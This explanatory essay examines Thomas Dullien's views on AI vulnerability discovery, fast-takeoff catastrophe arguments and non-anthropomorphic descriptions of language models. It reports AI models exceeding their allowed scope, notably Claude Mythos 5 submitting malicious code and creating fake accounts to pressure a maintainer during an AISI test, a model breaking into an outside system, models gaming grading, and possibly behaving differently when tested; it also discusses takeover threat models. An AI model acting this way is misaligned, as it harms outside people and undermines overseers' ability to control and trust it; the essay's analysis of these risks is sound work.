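Much larger projects have also used language models to find vulnerabilities, and they too rely on checking the results. One is Big Sleep, an AI agent developed by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Dullien's former team. In October 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that let a program access memory before the start of a buffer. Google Project Zero (2024) called this the first real-world vulnerability the agent had found. The SQLite developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release.

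The system used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Willison highlighted the team's decision to look for variants of flaws that developers had already fixed. Attackers kept finding variants by hand that fuzzing had missed. Looking for a specific pattern based on a known flaw is a much narrower task for the model than searching a whole program for anything wrong.

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) described it as a memory-corruption flaw in every version before 3.50.2. Google Cloud said it believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild. But Google's threat intelligence group helped the agent, and according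 to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, the company refused to explain how the agent had stopped the attack. It is therefore hard to tell how much the model contributed.

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes the final in August 2025 as the largest test of autonomous vulnerability analysis to date. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects written in C or Java. Each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

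Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that won the $3 million second prize, explained that teams earned points for finding vulnerabilities, proving they existed and patching them correctly. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung Research, won the first prize of $4 million. According to OpenSSF, an open-source security organisation, its members were sceptical of AI tools at first. They ended up combining language models with fuzzing and symbolic execution, a technique that works out mathematically which inputs make a program take a given path.

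The fourth-placed team reported in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) that its system found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14. Even if the system used its whole budget, that comes to about $4,800 per vulnerability, not counting the work of building it. The system fixed only half of what it found, even though nobody had to persuade a busy maintainer to accept the patches.

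None of the posts listed on Dullien's site is about either project, so his opinion of them is unknown.

### Reports and exploits in 2026

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, had the same problem as Dullien but on a much larger scale. In 2024 and 2025 he complained repeatedly about AI-written vulnerability reports that looked professional but described flaws that didn't exist. Senders could produce these reports with almost no effort, but volunteers had to spend time disproving each one. In January 2026, curl ended its programme of paying people for reporting vulnerabilities.

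But Stenberg doesn't reject AI tools. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent him a list of problems that such tools had found in curl, and the list led to dozens of fixes, mostly for minor bugs. If every report had to include a receipt, meaning an input that triggers the flaw and a recording of what happens, a maintainer could dismiss many of the false ones without studying the code. Real reports would still add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

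Models have also improved a lot since Dullien's experiment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

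This may be partly because an agent can test its own exploits, so it doesn't need a second agent to judge its reasoning. It can't test a claim that a crash is harmless in the same way, because even many failed attempts to exploit a bug don't prove that the bug can't be exploited.

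## Why does he reject the case for AI catastrophe, and do his arguments hold?

If models can write working exploits, an AI might do serious damage that nobody intended. In *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)*, published in July 2024, Dullien argued against the most extreme version of this fear, a "fast takeoff" in which an AI improves itself suddenly and gains overwhelming power before people can respond. He took the scenario from a 2023 Bankless podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

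Dullien summarised the story in five steps. People build an AI that makes better decisions than any human. They have it improve itself. It gains an "immense technological advantage". It decides it is in conflict with humanity. It then persuades some people to do physical tasks that let it build something deadly, which in the interview was a self-replicating "diamondoid bacteria".

He called belief in this story hysteria and compared an earlier version of it, Ray Kurzweil's predictions of ever faster progress, to a messianic religion. These descriptions aren't evidence about whether the steps could happen, but most of the post addresses that question.

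### Can an AI think its way to power?

Dullien argues that an AI trained on human text would never understand how hard it is to make a biased coin, because writing contains many falsehoods and leaves out most practical knowledge. Probability textbooks are full of biased coins, but he and another mathematician once spent a drunken evening trying to make one with tape and pliers, and found it very hard to achieve even a reliable 52:48 bias. They had to bend a coin so much that it no longer looked like a coin.

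The coin is a good example of how text can mislead, but "never" is too strong. Dullien's account of the difficulty is text that a model can learn from. Models can also do more than read. When his crash-triage agent produced false diagnoses, he addressed the problem by letting it run the program and observe the result.

He next argues that new technology needs experiments, however intelligent the inventor. Engineers still have to check simulations of crosswinds on trains against physical tests. He assumes that Chinese state hackers have stolen every document the major chipmakers ever put on a computer, yet this hasn't taught China to make cutting-edge chips, because the documents leave out the details of the manufacturing process. The chip example is weaker than it looks, because he only assumes the theft, and export controls also stop China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines.

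People who fear a takeoff often point to Go. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note that within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. Dullien replies that Go has fixed, known rules, and that a program can play and score huge numbers of games with little computation. Nobody can accurately simulate even water splashing into a sink with little computation, and every real experiment takes time and money. Making a wafer of chips, for example, takes five to eight weeks or longer.

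This is his strongest argument, but it limits how fast an AI could develop physical technology, not how far it could eventually get. The delay also varies a lot. The newsletter Import AI (2026) described drones from the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind that learned to race by trial and error and beat skilled human pilots. A drone race is short, so a system can practise many times. A new weapon that needed its own factory would take much longer, and people would have more chances to notice.

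Dullien also doubts that intelligence alone brings power. If intelligence requires only greater scale, he says, orcas and sperm whales may already be superintelligent. He asks how quickly an orca with all of humanity's written knowledge and a keyboard for sending emails could kill everyone. He thinks humans built technology because they also had thumbs and an environment where they could make fire.

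The orca example shows that a large brain and a library aren't enough. But an orca is a poor stand-in for a language model, which can write a persuasive email and a working exploit. Dullien's own security research suggests that an attacker can do a great deal from a keyboard, because the world is full of cheap processors to take over. An AI that wanted to survive without people would still need something to run power stations and chip factories. That is a serious obstacle to killing everyone soon, but less of an obstacle to gaining control over the people who run them.

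### Physical limits and risky moves

Dullien argues that "you cannot accidentally create capital-G God". He says many takeoff stories treat computing and information as if they took no physical resources, and he cites Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. He concludes that an AI can't track every atom in the atmosphere and arrange their collisions to burn half the Earth.

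He is right about the physics, but the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is very small. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one kilowatt-hour is in principle enough to erase about 10²⁷ bits. Today's computers use far more energy than this minimum. In any case, an AI only has to outperform its opponents, who are subject to the same physics.

Dullien's argument about conflict is more useful. Military wargames use random numbers because moves often fail, and almost every move gives the opponent an opening. He finds it baffling that the AI in these stories discovers a series of nearly risk-free moves and leaves no evidence before it strikes. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that the whole plan goes unnoticed is only about 35%.

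That calculation assumes that detection ends the attempt. Dullien argued in 2017 that attackers get many tries and that each new one costs less, which could apply to an AI running as thousands of copies. The calculation also assumes that people notice the evidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that reached the internet in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These agents left plenty of evidence, as Dullien would expect. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company didn't discover until August that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January. Nothing suggests that the model was carrying out a secret plan, since its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but the company still missed the break-in for seven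 months.

### Mathematics, software and scientific revolutions

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory to test a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many other results in computer science depended on this assumption. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) mentions hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

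These results don't contradict what Dullien said about coins, trains and chips. But AI research is also largely software, so his argument about experiments applies least to AI improving itself. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Training experiments still need expensive computers, but researchers don't have to wait eight weeks for a wafer to try each new idea.

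Dullien's last argument concerns what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called scientific revolutions, in which scientists replace one framework with another. A revolution changes how scientists write, so a model that learns to imitate text from before it should be bad at producing what comes after. Some people replied that models can pick up new ideas from their prompts. Dullien wasn't convinced, because the models of 2024 couldn't write a passage made up of word pairs that were rare or absent in their training text.

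Reinforcement learning weakens this argument, as Dullien's own later explanation shows. In a June 2026 post on the economics of reinforcement learning, he credited it with most of the past year's progress in coding and mathematics. Developers give a model a problem it has a small chance of solving, run many copies, and train the model on the successful attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a thousand attempts should produce about ten solutions. Training on those makes similar solutions more likely. The model is then no longer just imitating human writing, and over many rounds its output can become very different from what people write.

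This works best when a computer can check the answer. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis surprised many researchers, but it met the existing standard for a proof. In a scientific revolution, scientists may disagree about what counts as a good answer, so what the training should reward is less clear. Dullien's argument may still apply to scientific revolutions, but it no longer supports a general claim that language models can't produce important new ideas.

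### Christiano's warning

Dullien said he was focusing on the fast takeoff, so his post doesn't cover people who use AI to do harm, or governments and companies that gradually hand decisions to AI until they can't take them back. His work on cheap attacks is a good reason to worry about misuse.

Paul Christiano's warning of November 2026 is closer to Dullien's target but relies on a different mechanism. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking as a private citizen. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals are in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to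 stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die. If development goes as fast as possible, he puts the chance at about a coin flip.

Paul Christiano's case for AI catastrophe has two main parts. The first, which Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards models for high scores, which isn't the same as teaching them to help people, and models are learning to game the grading. The second is that he expects AI to take over much of the work of AI research, so that systems improve faster than people can check them. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down, and that the risk of a takeover was closer to 10% than 1%.

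Like the Bankless story, this scenario involves rapid self-improvement, but it doesn't require an AI to invent a miracle weapon by thought alone. Much of Dullien's post therefore doesn't apply to it. The disagreement is mostly about how well skills learned on computers transfer to the rest of the world. Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence in every field, which is closer to Dullien's position. Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements, and nobody has a good way to check them.

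### A model as a function

In the 2024 post, Dullien said little about why an AI would be in conflict with people. He addressed this a year later in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), where he argued that human concepts such as "values" and "ethics" don't apply to a language model.

Dullien asks readers to picture each word as a point in a many-dimensional space. (Models use tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.) A text is then a path from point to point. The model takes the path so far, calculates a probability for every possible next point, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. He compares this to the game Snake, with the tail disappearing once the path gets too long. To him, asking whether such a function will "wake up" is like asking a meteorologist whether a weather simulation will.

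Some paths are harmful if a person acts on them or a computer executes them. On this view, alignment means limiting the probability of those paths. If *x* is the prompt, *y* is a complete output and *B* is the set of all undesirable outputs, the goal is:

P(*B* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*) ≤ ε

The sum covers every *y* in *B*, and ε is the risk people are willing to accept. The probability of one output is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Suppose *B* contains only two three-word outputs, one with word probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05 and the other with 0.2, 0.01 and 0.05. Each output has a probability of 0.0001. The total is 0.0002, so the model produces an undesirable output about once in 5,000 runs.

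Nobody can write down *B*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens. Even searching them all would require a definition of "undesirable", and Dullien says people can mostly only give examples. Whether an output is undesirable also depends on context, since the same command can be a legitimate security test on one computer and a crime on another. For any undesirable output, someone can look for the prompt that makes it most likely, so a low probability on ordinary prompts offers limited protection.

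Dullien could specify exactly which output was forbidden in his proof about the password server, but he can't do that for a model that can write anything.

Developers can estimate the risk by running a model many times and checking what it produces. If they see no bad outputs in three million independent runs, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million. But the estimate applies only to prompts like the ones they tested, and it assumes that they recognise every bad output.

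Dullien still thinks language models are important. He described progress as a "pretty steep improvement curve" and said that models might have as much impact as electrification, even if they never come close to general human ability. His grandfather was born in 1904, in the age of gas lamps and horse carriages, and lived to see two world wars, nuclear power and computers. Dullien expects the next few decades to bring changes on a similar scale, and he thinks talk of machine minds will make those changes harder to manage.

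### Are human words useful?

In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke agrees that a language model is a function and that human brains are far more complex, but he points out that most people use models that developers have trained further to act as helpful assistants. This training makes a model's answers consistent enough for people to recognise something like a personality. Calling OpenAI's 4o model "more obsequious" than its o3 model conveys the same information as saying that 4o more often produces text that people would read as obsequious, in fewer words.

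Describing models in human terms can also help with prediction. Someone who knows that a model is obsequious can guess that it will praise a bad business plan, even if nobody has tested it on one. Dullien's formula allows for that behaviour but gives no reason to expect it. Goedecke adds that people have often been wrong to deny that others have inner lives, so it is safer to use human language. That is a reason to be careful about how we treat models, but it doesn't make human descriptions of them more accurate.

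Other critics cite evidence about what happens inside the model. *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025) quotes the economist Scott Cunningham on evidence that Claude plans its rhymes. Before Claude begins the second line of a poem, parts of its network that represent possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", become active. The post rejects the idea that this amounts to thinking, but the evidence shows that calling a model a function doesn't rule out planning, since a chess program is also a function and still searches several moves ahead.

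Dullien says that people, unlike models, are so poorly understood that he can't begin to put a probability on what someone will say. A reader in an online discussion of *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* replied that anyone can tell an ordinary remark about sleep is much more likely than a string of random words. The reader still agreed with Dullien about ethics and emotions, because what people say is connected to the rest of their lives.

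### The Mythos 5 incident

An incident in July 2026 is a practical test of the two ways of talking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI said no real-world harm resulted.

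Dullien's description explains why this was possible. The testers had connected a text generator to the internet, and nobody could have listed in advance every sequence of commands it shouldn't produce. AISI now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, a sensible precaution that also follows from Dullien's description.

But his description wouldn't have led the testers to expect fake accounts. Someone who described the model as pursuing a goal, with the maintainer in the way, could at least have predicted that it would try another method when the first was blocked. This prediction doesn't require the model to have feelings or be conscious.

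Describing models in human terms also leads to bad predictions. Most people who say that an action would hurt someone are less likely to do it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies showed similar problems. On Dullien's view this is less surprising, because a question about harm and a hacking exercise are different prompts, and nothing guarantees that the outputs will be consistent. The headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) suggests cruelty, which doesn't explain why the model's answers and actions differed.

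Newer models behaved better in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models recognising that they are being tested. In Dullien's terms, the question is how much the attack rate changes when researchers remove clues that the situation is a test. If the rate rises sharply, good test results are weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

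A single failure rate for "Claude" would mean very little, because context matters a great deal. Before the AISI incident, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins, or one in 47,000. The rate of unsanctioned actions in AISI's test was about one in five. The two tests involved different models and counted different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

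It is possible to reject describing AI in human terms without dismissing the danger. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, but still takes the year's incidents seriously.

### "Distillation attacks"

Dullien's June 2026 post applies his concern about language to business. Reinforcement learning is expensive because most attempts at a hard problem fail. Once a company sells access to the trained model, a competitor can ask it for solutions and train its own model on them for much less money. AI companies call this a "distillation attack".

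Dullien uses "distillation" only for training a smaller model on the word probabilities that a larger model calculates, which requires access to the larger model's internals. He thinks companies borrowed the word because it suggests bootlegging, and added "attack" because only bad people attack, which presents a problem with their business model as a moral wrong. He points out that these companies trained their own models on pirated books. They can close the account of a customer who breaks their terms of service, but in his view they don't own what their models write. He prefers the phrase "training on model output".

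Dullien's economic argument is sound. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* says that copying abilities learned through reinforcement learning is "much, much cheaper" than the original training. But Redwood also uses "distillation" to mean training on another model's outputs when discussing AI safety, so the broader meaning isn't just a way to accuse competitors. Dullien's objection to the word "attack" is stronger. In *Updates, August 2026*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel calls "distillation attacks" "a darkly funny term" and says very little is known about how people carry them out or how well they work.

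Dullien doesn't always follow his own advice. In 2024 he called the fear of a fast takeoff "hysteria" and described LessWrong, a forum where many people who share that fear write, as a more high-brow version of 4chan. Those are loaded terms too, and they make it easier to dismiss people without answering their view.
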